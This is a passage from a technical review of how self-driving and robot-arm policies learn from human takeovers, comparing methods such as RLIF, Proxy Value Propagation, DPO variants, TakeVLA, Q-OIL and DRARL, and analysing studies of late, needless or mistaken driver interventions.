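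All this depends on people intervening at informative moments. For their simulations, Luo and colleagues wrote that assumption down as a formula. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be how good the person believes action *a* to be in situation *s*. The person intervenes with probability *β* if

*Q*(*s*, the person's action) > *Q*(*s*, the policy's action) + *δ*,

and with probability 1 − *β* otherwise. With *β* at 0.95, the person catches 95 percent of the mistakes larger than the margin *δ* and steps in needlessly 5 percent of the time. The formula keeps the person's judgement separate from their skill. Someone may recognise poor driving while being a poor driver.

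Luo and colleagues also prove limits on how far the finished policy can fall short of the best possible one. For DAgger, which repeatedly adds human answers to the training data, the limit depends on how well the person drives. For RLIF, it depends on the better of the person's driving and their judgement. Both limits also include the same error term. With RLIF, a poor driver who is a good judge can therefore train a policy that drives better than they do.

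The experts in this test were programs, some of them deliberately made bad at the task. The table shows average scores across three levels of expert, where 100 matches a very good expert.

| Simulated task | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| One-legged hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

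The gap between RLIF and HG-DAgger, which copies the corrections, was widest with the worst experts. When the walker's expert reached only 20 percent of the reference score, RLIF scored 102.9 and HG-DAgger scored 11.9. Random interventions carry no information about mistakes, so the lower scores in the middle column support the claim that timing matters. The hopper's scores in that column were still high, which suggests that the starting data or the expert's own actions also contributed.

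With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF learned in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to fit a peg into a tight hole every time. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95 percent of attempts. Luo and colleagues did not test it on a car, and they note that letting a policy learn by trial and error under human supervision raises its own safety questions, even with a safety driver.

### Giving the rejected action a low value

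RLIF uses the moment of the takeover but treats the driver's correction as optional. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that uses the correction too, with +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the action the policy would have taken, but the policy learned nothing useful.

Reinforcement learning calculates an action's value partly from what happens next. Once the person takes over, the car never carries out the policy's action, so nobody knows what it would have led to, and the computer cannot use the −1. That leaves only the +1 for human control, which the policy could get by always driving badly enough to make the person take over.

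Their solution, which they first presented in 2023, sets the values directly instead of deriving them from a reward. During a takeover the computer keeps asking the policy what it would do and stores that beside the person's action. A network then learns a value *Q* for each, where higher is better, by minimising

(*Q*(*s*, person's action) − 1)² + (*Q*(*s*, policy's action) + 1)².

If the network currently gives the wide path around the cyclist a value of 0.2 and the narrow one 0.7, the first term is 0.64 and the second 2.89. Most of the loss therefore comes from the rejected path, and training keeps lowering that path's value until it reaches −1. The policy learns to choose actions with high values. One drawback is that the network has to give opposite values to nearly identical actions if the policy starts to agree with the driver before the takeover ends.

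These labels cover only the moments when a person was driving. To reach the rest, Peng and colleagues add a second quantity to minimise, which compares the values at successive moments:

(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *γ* × the highest *Q* available in the next situation)².

Here *γ* is the discount, the weight of 0.9 in the earlier examples. If the person's action has a value of 1, the action that led to that situation should have a value of 0.9, and the one before it 0.81. This is the "propagation" in the method's name, and it lets the policy learn from the long stretches when nobody intervened. The formula uses the value of the best action in the next situation, so the +1 spreads back to earlier actions while the −1 stays with the rejected action. But the network gives similar values to similar situations, so when a driver rejects squeezing past one cyclist, the value of squeezing past another also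 falls.

People supervised the training with a keyboard in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. After 40,000 steps, the policy reached its destination in 86 percent of test drives, compared with 97 percent for human drivers. A version trained without spreading values succeeded in 22 percent, and HG-DAgger succeeded in 5 percent with slightly more data. A standard reinforcement-learning method with a hand-written reward reached 82 percent, but it took a million steps and crashed about 2,760 times during training, compared with 77 crashes for the human-supervised policy.

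In the CARLA simulator, the success rate was 73 percent, compared with 47 percent for HG-DAgger and 60 percent for the best of the other methods that learn from human interventions. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, the policy learned its driving task in 16 minutes. The exact margins are uncertain because Peng and colleagues repeated the experiments involving people fewer times than the automatic ones and report the best version of the policy from each.

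Two practical choices mattered as much as the formula. As the policy improved, takeovers made up a shrinking share of the data, and the policy could forget what it had learned from them. In some drives the car failed to accelerate at the start, although the person had shown it how several times. Peng and colleagues therefore drew half of every training batch from takeovers. Without this balancing, the success rate in CARLA was 33 percent. They also removed random variation from the policy's actions. With that variation, the car sometimes swerved too suddenly for people to respond in time, and the success rate fell to 20 percent.

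The method assumes that every action the person takes deserves a value of +1. Peng and colleagues also assume that the supervisor pays attention throughout, and they found that poor corrections damage the training.

### From values to preferences

A value of −1 is arbitrary, because the takeover shows only that the driver thought one action better than the other. A preference pair records this comparison without assigning a number to either action. DriveDPO trained on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose formula follows from an assumption about how people choose.

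Suppose every action *a* has a hidden reward *r*(*a*), and people prefer *w* to *l* with probability

*σ*(*r*(*w*) − *r*(*l*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If *w* is better by 2, it is 88 percent. Engineers used to train one network to estimate these rewards and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earned a lot of reward without straying far from the old policy. DPO does both at once. The policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and staying close satisfies

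*r*(*a*) = *β* log(*π*(*a*) / *π*_old(*a*)) + a constant,

where *π*(*a*) is the probability it gives to the action, *π*_old(*a*) is the old policy's probability, and *β* sets how strongly it should stay close. The constant is the same for every action in a given situation, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Engineers can then train the policy on the pairs directly, by minimising

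−log *σ*( *β* log(*π*(*w*) / *π*_old(*w*)) − *β* log(*π*(*l*) / *π*_old(*l*)) ).

The quantity shrinks when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. With *β* = 0.1, it differs between the two outcomes beside the cyclist that were indistinguishable under copying. In both, the wide path's probability rises to 0.35. The quantity is 0.57 if that probability comes from the narrow path, and 0.60 if the narrow path's probability stays at 0.60.

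DPO can also fail, because it compares only two actions and ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose the wide path falls from 0.05 to 0.04 while the narrow one falls from 0.60 to 0.01. The quantity DPO minimizes drops to 0.52, which is better than in either of the other outcomes, but the policy now gives 95 percent of the probability to paths that no driver chose. Copying prevents this because it trains the policy to make the driver's path more probable.

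### Extending a takeover to the next few moments

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) combine learning from preferences with copying the person's actions, and get more preference pairs from each takeover. They observe that a policy that makes a mistake now will probably repeat it over the next few steps, so the person has to keep correcting it.

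Their system predicts where the car will be over the next second if it continues with the same action, and shows this path on the screen. If the path leads into another vehicle, the person can take over before the car gets there. Because the car then never reaches the dangerous positions, ordinary copying would have no examples for them. Cai and colleagues therefore assume that the person would have preferred the same correction over the same mistake at each of the next few predicted positions, and they add one preference pair for each position.

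The assumption gets weaker with distance. Turning the wheel slightly to the left may be right when the car is a metre from a parked van, but far too little when the gap is 30 centimetres. With too few predicted positions, on the other hand, the pairs won't cover the dangerous ones. Cai and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall relative to the human is at most on the order of

√(*ε* + *δ*_pref) + *δ*_dist,

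where *ε* is the remaining training error, *δ*_pref measures how badly the assumed corrections fit, and *δ*_dist measures how much the positions in the pairs differ from those the policy really meets. Looking further ahead increases *δ*_pref and reduces *δ*_dist. In MetaDrive, the best compromise was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

The next table shows results with real people after 10,000 training steps, except for plain copying, which used 20,000 steps of human driving.

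| Method | Success rate | Steps with the person driving |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 0% | 20,000 |
| EIL | 1% | 6,900 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45% | 3,200 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 46% | 4,900 |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 76% | 2,900 |
| *Human driver* | 95% | – |

The training took 12 minutes. Proxy Value Propagation had reached 86 percent in its own tests with four times as many steps, so the table is better evidence of how fast the methods learn than of how well they eventually drive.

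A further experiment, with a program in place of the human, bears more directly on whether the rejected action itself matters. The complete method succeeded in 81 percent of drives, compared with 42 percent for copying alone and 4 percent for preferences alone. When Cai and colleagues kept the pairs but replaced each rejected action with a random one, success fell to 38 percent, slightly below copying alone. The benefit therefore came from pushing the policy away from the particular action it had been about to take.

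Cai and colleagues use a formula like DPO's but without the old policy, because their method trains from scratch. Standard DPO did equally well, with 80 percent success, but it needed an old policy trained on 10,000 steps of demonstrations. The method also reached 78 percent success with a crude prediction that all other traffic stays still, though all the experiments took place in simulation. On a real road, that prediction would often be wrong about a pedestrian or a car pulling out.

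### TakeAD: preference pairs for a trained policy

*TakeAD* applies the same combination to a policy that can already drive. The policy gives probabilities to 4,096 standard paths and, separately, to a few fixed settings of the accelerator, brake and steering. The car blends the two outputs. Training goes through repeated rounds in CARLA:

1. The policy drives while a second program, PDM-Lite, plans in shadow mode. PDM-Lite follows fixed rules and receives the exact position of everything in the simulator.
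2. PDM-Lite takes over if it predicts a collision, or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. It then drives for two seconds.
3. The policy learns to copy these corrections, mixed with earlier ones and the original demonstrations.
4. The policy trains on preference pairs from the latest takeovers, with PDM-Lite's action as the preferred one.

No human rejects anything here, and *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that disagrees with the expert isn't necessarily driving unsafely.

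For the last step, *TakeAD* uses a simplified relative of DPO called SimPO, which leaves out the old policy and adds a margin *γ* (unrelated to the discount above). The loss, meaning the quantity to minimise, is

−log *σ*( *β* log *π*(*w*) − *β* log *π*(*l*) − *γ* ) + log *σ*(−*γ*),

with both *β* and *γ* set to 0.1. If the policy gives the expert's path a probability of 0.05 and its own favourite 0.60, the calculation goes as follows:

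- The logarithms are −3.00 and −0.51, so their difference is −2.48.
- Multiplying by *β* gives −0.248, and subtracting *γ* gives −0.348.
- *σ*(−0.348) is 0.414, and −log 0.414 is about 0.88.
- The correction term, log *σ*(−0.1), is −0.74, which brings the loss down to about 0.14.

If training moves the two probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40, the loss falls to 0.04. It reaches zero once the expert's path is the policy's most probable path. The changes then stop because *w* and *l* are the same path and their logarithms cancel. The researchers say the correction term prevents unnecessary changes after that point, but the term is a constant, so it cannot affect how the policy changes.

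The rejected path *l* is always the one the policy ranks highest at that point in training, which may no longer be the one it ranked highest when PDM-Lite took over. If a third path comes to rank highest, training pushes that one down too, which DPO fails to do. Training can also penalise a path that the car never began to follow before the takeover.

After four rounds, the policy's driving score on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive rose from 61.82 to 71.39. The share of routes it completed on time and without a violation rose from 25.35 to 40.83 percent. A fifth round brought no clear improvement. PDM-Lite, the policy's teacher, scores 96.25 and succeeds on 83.49 percent of routes. One reason for the gap is that the policy detects traffic lights as objects but doesn't recognise their colour.

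To separate copying from preferences, the researchers also trained the policy in four different ways, apparently for one round each.

| Training after a takeover | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.82 | 25.35% |
| Copying only | 63.64 | 29.82% |
| Preferences only | 63.44 | 33.18% |
| Both | 65.85 | 34.88% |

Copying and preferences improved the score by almost the same amount, and together they improved it by slightly more than the sum. Most of the gain in success rate came from preferences, and adding copying raised the number of successful routes by only about four out of 220. Preferences alone helped far more here than in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, probably because this policy could already drive and needed to change its behavior only in certain places.

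One round of copying and preferences together raised the driving score by less than a much simpler change. The policy tended to stay put after stopping, so the researchers had added a rule that presses the accelerator for a second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front. That rule alone had raised the score by 5.5 points.

### CoReVLA: human drivers in a simulator

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CoReVLA*, got the rejections from people. Their policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which can describe a scene in words as well as choose how to drive. They let it drive in simulated traffic until it got stuck or hit something. They then replayed the scene to a person in a virtual-reality headset, who watched from the driver's seat and took over when it became dangerous. They recorded the images, the driver's actions, where the driver was looking, and what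 the model had been about to do. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the driver's action to its own.

In one scene, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes in the rain to avoid a broken-down vehicle. The original model kept its speed because the car had left a gap, and it braked too late. After training on the driver's takeover, it changed lanes in time. In another scene, the human driver slowed down before anyone was visible, and a pedestrian then stepped out from behind roadside bushes. The retrained model slowed down in a different simulated scene, where a pedestrian ran out in front of a stopped car.

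The model's driving score rose from 53.26 to 72.18 and its success rate from 20 to 50 percent. Fang and colleagues measured this on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes, so the model succeeded on three more routes than before. Their claimed lead over other methods is unreliable because they compare these figures with the other methods' results on all 220 routes. They also did not train a version that only copied the same takeovers, so nobody can tell how much the rejected actions contributed.

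Pairs like these are harder to build from real traffic because the car never finishes carrying out the rejected plan, so Ren and colleagues use unpaired preferences from real takeovers.

### TakeVLA: the second before the takeover

Preference pairs still cover only what happens from the takeover onwards. TakeVLA, the successor to *TakeAD* described in *Learning from Mistakes*, also trains on the one second before the takeover. This is difficult because the expert, again PDM-Lite, was not yet driving, so there is no better action to copy.

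The researchers supply words instead. Their model writes a short sentence about what it should do and why, then chooses a path that fits the sentence. For the second before a takeover, they give it only the sentence it should have written, based on the reason for the takeover. They also make the wording more urgent, so that an instruction to decelerate and stay behind a vehicle, for example, becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision". The model has to work out the matching path from the connection between words and driving that it learned earlier.

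TakeVLA also replaces preference pairs with simulated trials. The model generates eight different responses to a recorded takeover scene, and a simple simulation follows each one for two seconds. Each response loses points for its distance from the expert's path, and another 30 whenever the car overlaps with another vehicle. Training then compares each response's total with the group's average. If six responses end with −2 points and two with −32, the average is −9.5. Dividing the differences from that average by the standard deviation gives +0.58 for each of the six and −1.73 for each of the two. The model becomes more likely to give responses like the six, and it moves away from responses like the two three times as strongly. Because the trials are simulated, the model can learn to reject mistakes it never made on the road.

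The table shows what each addition contributed in the first round. Time to collision is the distance to a vehicle or person ahead divided by the car's closing speed, averaged over the whole test.

| Training | Driving score | Success rate | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Copying corrections | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| … with more urgent wording | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
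| … and the second before the takeover | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| … and simulated trials | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Almost all of the improvement in the success rate came from copying. The later additions mainly made the car keep a greater margin, as one would expect from training on the moments before an emergency. After three rounds, the driving score reached 89.72 and the success rate 73.73 percent. The model performed best when a fifth of the training data came from takeovers and worst when all of it did, presumably because it then began to forget ordinary driving.

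Zhong and colleagues got a similar improvement from the same starting model, SimLingo, without penalising anything. They trained it only by copying, but chose more carefully what it copied. When they checked PDM-Lite's plans for the moments before a collision, they found that a fair number would not have prevented it. PDM-Lite usually brakes along its planned route, even when it can no longer stop in time. They therefore used a short simulation to test alternatives that also moved the car sideways or, at junctions, kept it rolling. The policy then copied a plan that avoided the collision, wherever one existed. In another set of drives, the expert took over only when normal braking was no longer enough but another plan could still work.

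This raised the driving score on Bench2Drive by 5.0 points, about the same as TakeVLA's 4.9, but raised the success rate by only 6.0 percentage points, compared with TakeVLA's 8.9. On a separate test with long routes, the driving score rose from 22 to 45. So an explicit penalty may matter less when the policy has a good action to copy for the seconds before a takeover. A program can find such an action in a simulator by returning to those seconds and trying again until it succeeds, but after a takeover on a real road, engineers have only what the driver did from the time they took over.

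## What if the driver took over too late, needlessly or wrongly?

Training on a faulty takeover can make a car drive worse, because most training methods treat the driver's correction as right and the car's plan as wrong. The driver may have taken over too late, taken over when the plan was fine, or done something worse than the plan. Engineers can discard such takeovers or try to repair them before training. In tests on rebuilt traffic scenes, a policy trained on repaired takeovers did better than one trained to copy the takeovers as recorded.

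Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane. If the driver waits two seconds too long and then brakes hard, a policy that copies the driver learns to brake late and hard. If the car was already going to stop smoothly and the driver took over because they were nervous, training makes the policy less likely to choose a good plan. If the driver swerves into the oncoming lane when braking would have been enough, the policy learns to swerve. The logs look alike in all three cases because each shows the system switching off and the driver doing something the policy had not planned.

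### How late are drivers' corrections?

On real roads, the danger often keeps growing for a moment after the driver takes over. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, with video and vehicle data from the ten seconds before and after each. About two thirds involved carmakers' own assistance systems, and the rest involved openpilot, an open-source alternative. They removed unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a traffic light. That left 6,206 in which the driver continued along the road.

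In 2,031 of these cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. Wang and Zhou found that in 78.5 percent of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than at any point in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

This doesn't mean that 78.5 percent of the drivers were late. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed, and *b* how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes each second by

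−1 + *s* × *b* / *c*².

A car 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of four seconds. That time keeps falling until the braking deceleration *b* exceeds 10²/40, or 2.5 metres per second squared, and even a prompt driver needs a moment to brake that hard.

Some drivers did take over with little time to spare, however. Wang and Zhou separately reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path. In 40 percent of those, the time to collision dropped below two seconds after the takeover. An engineer who labels everything after a takeover "favour" will therefore often give that label to the most dangerous second of the event.

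Wang and Zhou fitted a simple formula for human braking to 822 of the takeovers to see whether the car had braked later than a person would. They applied it to the time before takeovers, starting each calculation one second back and comparing the result with what the car did. A takeover was more likely the more urgently the car was closing in compared with the formula's prediction. But this comparison barely improved their forecasts of when drivers would take over, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The formula is also an odd standard for good timing, since it describes how people brake after a takeover, when some of them are already late.

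### Takeovers when nothing was wrong

Most takeovers are not emergencies. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) studied 739 takeovers by 16 men who drove Cadillacs with Super Cruise or Teslas with Autopilot. Citing *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020), they say that takeovers started by drivers are normally less critical than those started by the car.

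A computer grouped the 739 takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In 467 of them, or 63 percent, the car's speed and steering hardly changed. Only 32 fell into the group the researchers called evasive manoeuvres. Another 171 involved strong braking from highway speed. Nearly half of these drivers reached an exit or a smaller road within a minute, on average about 15 seconds after taking over. They were braking for a turn-off rather than correcting a car that had failed to slow down, and the system's plan to keep going may have been good for a car staying on the highway.

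Researchers who have only vehicle data must guess why the driver took over. In an earlier study, Gershon and colleagues sorted 428 Super Cruise disengagements by whether they served the trip as a whole, a particular manoeuvre or the moment-to-moment control of the car, but they also lacked the drivers' own explanations. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues collected such explanations for *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024). Porsche employees commuted for a week in a car that controlled its own speed while they steered. After each intervention, they recorded a spoken note of what they had done and why. The final data covered 17 drivers and 3,335 interventions, about one every 1.7 minutes.

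| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% |
| Traffic the system was not designed to handle | 27.7% |
| Wrong map or sensor information | 12.3% |
| Unintentional | 2.3% |
| Unknown or other | 3.7% |

Only about one intervention in eight corrected a factual error by the system, such as failing to detect a vehicle. More than a quarter concerned situations outside the system's intended scope, such as red lights, which it could not respond to at all. These shares give every driver equal weight. Drivers seemed to judge the out-of-scope interventions differently, because those who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system, but out-of-scope interventions showed no significant link with satisfaction.

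These percentages don't apply to a car that steers and stops at lights by itself. Schwager and colleagues also counted small changes to the set speed, which an engineer would not normally call a takeover. But if engineers took the raw log and labelled the car's behaviour before each of the 3,335 interventions as "avoid", most of the labels would be misleading, because they would record a driver's taste or a missing feature.

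Some of this sorting can be automated. According to *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), earlier work trained neural networks to distinguish interventions that the system's design required from those the driver chose to make. This distinction doesn't show whether a chosen intervention was a good idea. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* groups the reasons Tesla users gave in interviews for disengagements into 35 kinds, five of which concern the driver's own state and wouldn't be visible in a recording of the road.

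### When the correction is worse than the plan

To tell whether a correction was better than the car's plan, researchers would have to know how both would have turned out. They can't know that on a road, but they can come close with a simulated robot arm. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object. They watched two camera views and took over with a hand-held controller when they thought the arm was failing or making too little progress.

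The researchers had separately trained a policy to do each task well, and a network to estimate the value of any action, which was higher if the action led to the goal in fewer steps. They used this network to compare each human correction with what the arm would have done at the same moment. Depending on the participant, the human action had the higher estimated value in 51.8 to 69.9 percent of cases. Choosing between the two actions at random would pick the better one 50 percent of the time.

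Teegavarapu and colleagues also converted the values into time. If *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of steps to the goal after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *a*\* is the best action, they define the action's suboptimality as

*n*(*s*, *a*) / *n*(*s*, *a*\*).

A perfect action scores 1. Corrections averaged 3.16, so they left the arm more than three times as far from finishing as the best action would have. Human demonstrations of the same tasks averaged 1.91. People probably do worse when correcting because they start from an awkward position they didn't choose. In 30.1 percent of the corrections, the arm ended up further from its goal than when the person took over.

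Drivers' corrections are probably better than this, because most drivers have used a steering wheel for years, while the participants were moving an arm in three dimensions while watching a screen. The value network can also give a sensible action a low score because it belongs to a different way of doing the task. If the trained policy grasps an object from the left, a person's attempt to grasp it from the right may get a low score, although either would work. Similarly, a driver who passes a stopped van and a policy that waits behind it may both be right, but a policy trained on a mixture of the two could start to pass and then hesitate.

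The study also casts doubt on a common assumption about when people step in. In the simulations for RLIF, Luo and colleagues assumed that a person intervenes when the current action is much worse than their own. In these recordings, the arm's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. What distinguished those moments was that the arm had stopped making progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore model the probability of a takeover as

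- *α* if *V*(now) − *V*(*k* steps ago) < *δ*,
- *β* otherwise,

where *V* is the value of the situation, *δ* is the least progress the person will tolerate, and *α* and *β* allow for some randomness. On recordings they had kept aside, this rule caught 61 percent of the moments of intervention, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on the quality of single actions. Both rules gave many false alarms, and only 17.5 percent of the moments that the better one flagged were real interventions. Still, the result suggests that engineers should look for the mistake over a stretch of time and not only in the last action before the takeover.

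Q-OIL, the training method from this study, treats a correction as a hint. It trains the robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a small bonus for each step under human control. The bonus encourages the robot to try actions like the person's, and the task reward determines whether it keeps them.

As with the +1 that Peng and colleagues tried, the robot could earn this bonus by failing until someone helps. Q-OIL avoids that by using two value networks. One learns only from the task reward. The other learns from

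task reward + bonus + *γ* × (the first network's value for the next situation),

where *γ* is the discount on future rewards. The policy follows the second network. Since the value of the next situation comes from the network without the bonus, the bonus doesn't spread back to the actions that made the person take over.

In one test, a real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 percent of attempts. The robot never completed the task when trained with a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections. Q-OIL would be harder to use on a car, because it requires the machine to keep trying things out while it learns.

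### DRARL: looking for a cause

*DRARL* tries to sort takeovers by searching the seconds before each one for something that could have confused the policy. It only considers surprising behaviour by other road users:

1. A network trained on the policy's past driving predicts where each nearby road user might be one second later. It makes 1,000 predictions, which a computer turns into a map of probabilities.
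2. If the road user's real position had a probability below 0.01 percent, the computer marks the behaviour as unfamiliar.
3. The computer works back from the takeover to the start of the recording and repeats this check for everyone nearby. The cause starts with a road user's first unfamiliar behaviour and ends with the takeover.
4. If it finds none, it classes the takeover as casual and discards it.

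For example, a pedestrian at a crossing may look likely to wait but then suddenly speed up. The cause of the driver's takeover starts at that moment, even if the driver brakes two seconds later.

If there is a cause, the computer rebuilds the scene in CARLA, and the policy practises there by reinforcement learning. In some runs the pedestrian speeds up as in the recording. In others, a partly random program controls the pedestrian from that moment on, and the pedestrian usually doesn't speed up. This variety should keep the policy from learning to stop for every pedestrian. The policy never copies the driver's correction, so it doesn't matter whether the driver braked late or badly.

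The researchers started from 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in. They trained the policy on fewer than five cases of each kind and tested it on all 200.

| Training | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
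| Replaying the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Starting the cause at a random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the remaining runs, the car got stuck. This happened with DRARL's policy in 18 percent of the crossing cases and 13 percent of the cut-ins, but never with the policy trained on replays. Some of the DRARL policy's safety therefore came from excessive caution, though it was much less overcautious than the policy trained with random starting moments.

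The researchers also tried starting the cause at fixed times. Starting it at the moment of takeover led to almost no improvement from training, because the policy had already made its mistake by then. But an earlier start wasn't always better.

The evidence that DRARL can recognise needless takeovers is weaker. It found no cause in 92.5 percent of 2,400 test moments, but these were moments of ordinary driving that the researchers treated as takeovers. Real needless takeovers may be harder to recognise, since drivers are more likely to get nervous when someone nearby behaves oddly. In another test, a program stopped the car for litter that the driving policy couldn't detect, and DRARL correctly found no fault in the policy in 94.7 percent of 600 cases.

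DRARL's definition of a cause also excludes many real mistakes. If a car drifts towards a row of parked cars and the driver steers it away, nobody else has done anything unusual, so DRARL would discard the takeover as casual. DTCCL's filter could catch this mistake, because it lets the old policy drive through the rebuilt scene and keeps the case if the policy fails. But each filter needs an accurate reconstruction of the scene, at least for training.

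### Moving a late correction earlier

Ren and colleagues keep all 11,162 takeovers with usable data, without trying to decide which were justified. They change what the policy learns to copy in the six seconds before each takeover.

In ordinary copying, the training target at any moment is the path the car took over the next six seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing in the road 25 metres ahead. The driver takes over after two seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The pedestrian jumps back, and the car stops 7.5 metres beyond where they stood. A policy that copies this path learns to hold its speed for two seconds and then brake too late.

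Ren and colleagues make an alternative target by starting the correction earlier. If *p*(*t*) is the car's recorded position at time *t*, the path with the correction moved forward by Δ seconds is

*p*(*t* + Δ) − *p*(Δ).

The subtraction makes the new path start from the car's current position. In the example, moving the correction forward by one second gives these distances.

| Time after the plan | Recorded path | Correction one second earlier |
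|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 10 m | 10 m |
| 2 s | 20 m | 18 m |
| 3 s | 28 m | 22 m |
| 4 s | 32 m | 22.5 m |

The car now stops 2.5 metres before the pedestrian, although it brakes no harder than the driver did. Bi and colleagues also shifted corrections earlier, but an engineer using their method has to know how late the driver was. Ren and colleagues instead make five versions of each correction, shifted by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds, and choose among them later.

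Shifting a correction earlier doesn't always improve it. If the driver steered right into a side street, the same turn two seconds earlier might cross the kerb, and some of the shifted paths left the road. A large shift can also produce a path that begins in the middle of the correction, at a speed that doesn't match the car's. Ren and colleagues reject a shifted path if its initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second or its direction by more than 30 degrees, and replace it with a random variation of the recorded path.

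The alternatives also include the car's own plans, in case the takeover was needless or no shifted correction fits. The computer adds three variants of each of the policy's 32 candidate paths by randomly stretching or shrinking the path, both along the road and sideways. These 128 paths, the five shifted corrections and the recorded path make 134 possible targets.

### Marking a path as bad without naming a better one

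A second network, the *scorer*, then gives each of these paths a number. It learns what to prefer in two ways.

For ordinary automated driving and for what drivers did after taking over, it learns to give the highest score to whichever alternative lies closest to the recorded path. If *sᵢ* is the score of path *i*, and path *m* is the closest match, training minimises

−log [ *e*^*s*ₘ / (the sum of *e*^*sᵢ* over all the alternatives) ].

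This part of the training gives the six seconds before a takeover a tenth of the usual weight, because the path recorded then is suspect.

Those six seconds also get a penalty of their own. Ren and colleagues call it *unpaired preference* learning, because it marks the recorded path as undesirable without saying which other path was better. If *s*\* is the recorded path's score and *s̃* is the logarithm of the average of *e*^*sᵢ* over the alternatives, the penalty is

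log(1 + *e*^(*s*\* − *s̃*)).

If three alternatives score 0, 1 and 3, *s̃* is 2.07. When the recorded path scores 2, the penalty is 0.66. Lowering its score to 0 reduces the penalty to 0.12. Raising the scores of the alternatives would also reduce it, but the formula doesn't determine which of them should rise. The scorer has to learn that from the examples of good driving.

The scorer, which never runs in the car, then picks new training targets. It replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if the best alternative scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of the training data, this happened about 34 percent of the time. Finally, the policy trains on the new targets, updating only the parts of the network that propose paths and choose among them.

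This is also how the method handles needless takeovers. It penalises the driving before every takeover, even when the driver only wanted another route. But if the car's plan was good, it should resemble the many recordings of ordinary driving that the scorer has learned to score highly, so the scorer can still choose that plan or a similar one. This works only if needless takeovers don't follow a pattern. If drivers regularly took over when approaching a certain kind of junction just because they were nervous, the scorer could learn that the car's normal approach was bad.

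Ren and colleagues also tested a scorer trained on preference pairs, in the style of *TakeAD*. The pairs ranked the recorded path above the car's plan, even for the moments before the takeover. In the pedestrian example, the preferred path would be the one that holds its speed for two seconds and brakes too late. The scorer therefore learned to accept many of the paths it was supposed to replace, and it replaced only 29 percent of them.

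The policy passed 76.3 percent of the test scenes after training with these pairs, 77.2 percent when the scorer learned only from closest matches, and 81.4 percent with the unpaired penalty. The pairs also made the scorer worse at recognising good ordinary driving. On recordings without takeovers, the paths it chose were on average 1.91 metres from the human's over six seconds, compared with 1.56 metres with the unpaired penalty.

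### How well did the repaired corrections work?

For the main test, Ren and colleagues rebuilt 596 scenes from real takeovers that they had not used for training. Their software turned the recordings into changing three-dimensional scenes and used these to produce new camera images and lidar readings as the car moved. The policy drove in a closed loop and passed a scene if its output was valid and it hit no vehicle, person, obstacle or kerb.

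The table shows the share of scenes passed, out of the 587 that ran without technical faults. The scene counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of scene | Number | Before retraining | Copying the recordings | Repaired targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Oncoming traffic on a narrow road | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
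| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

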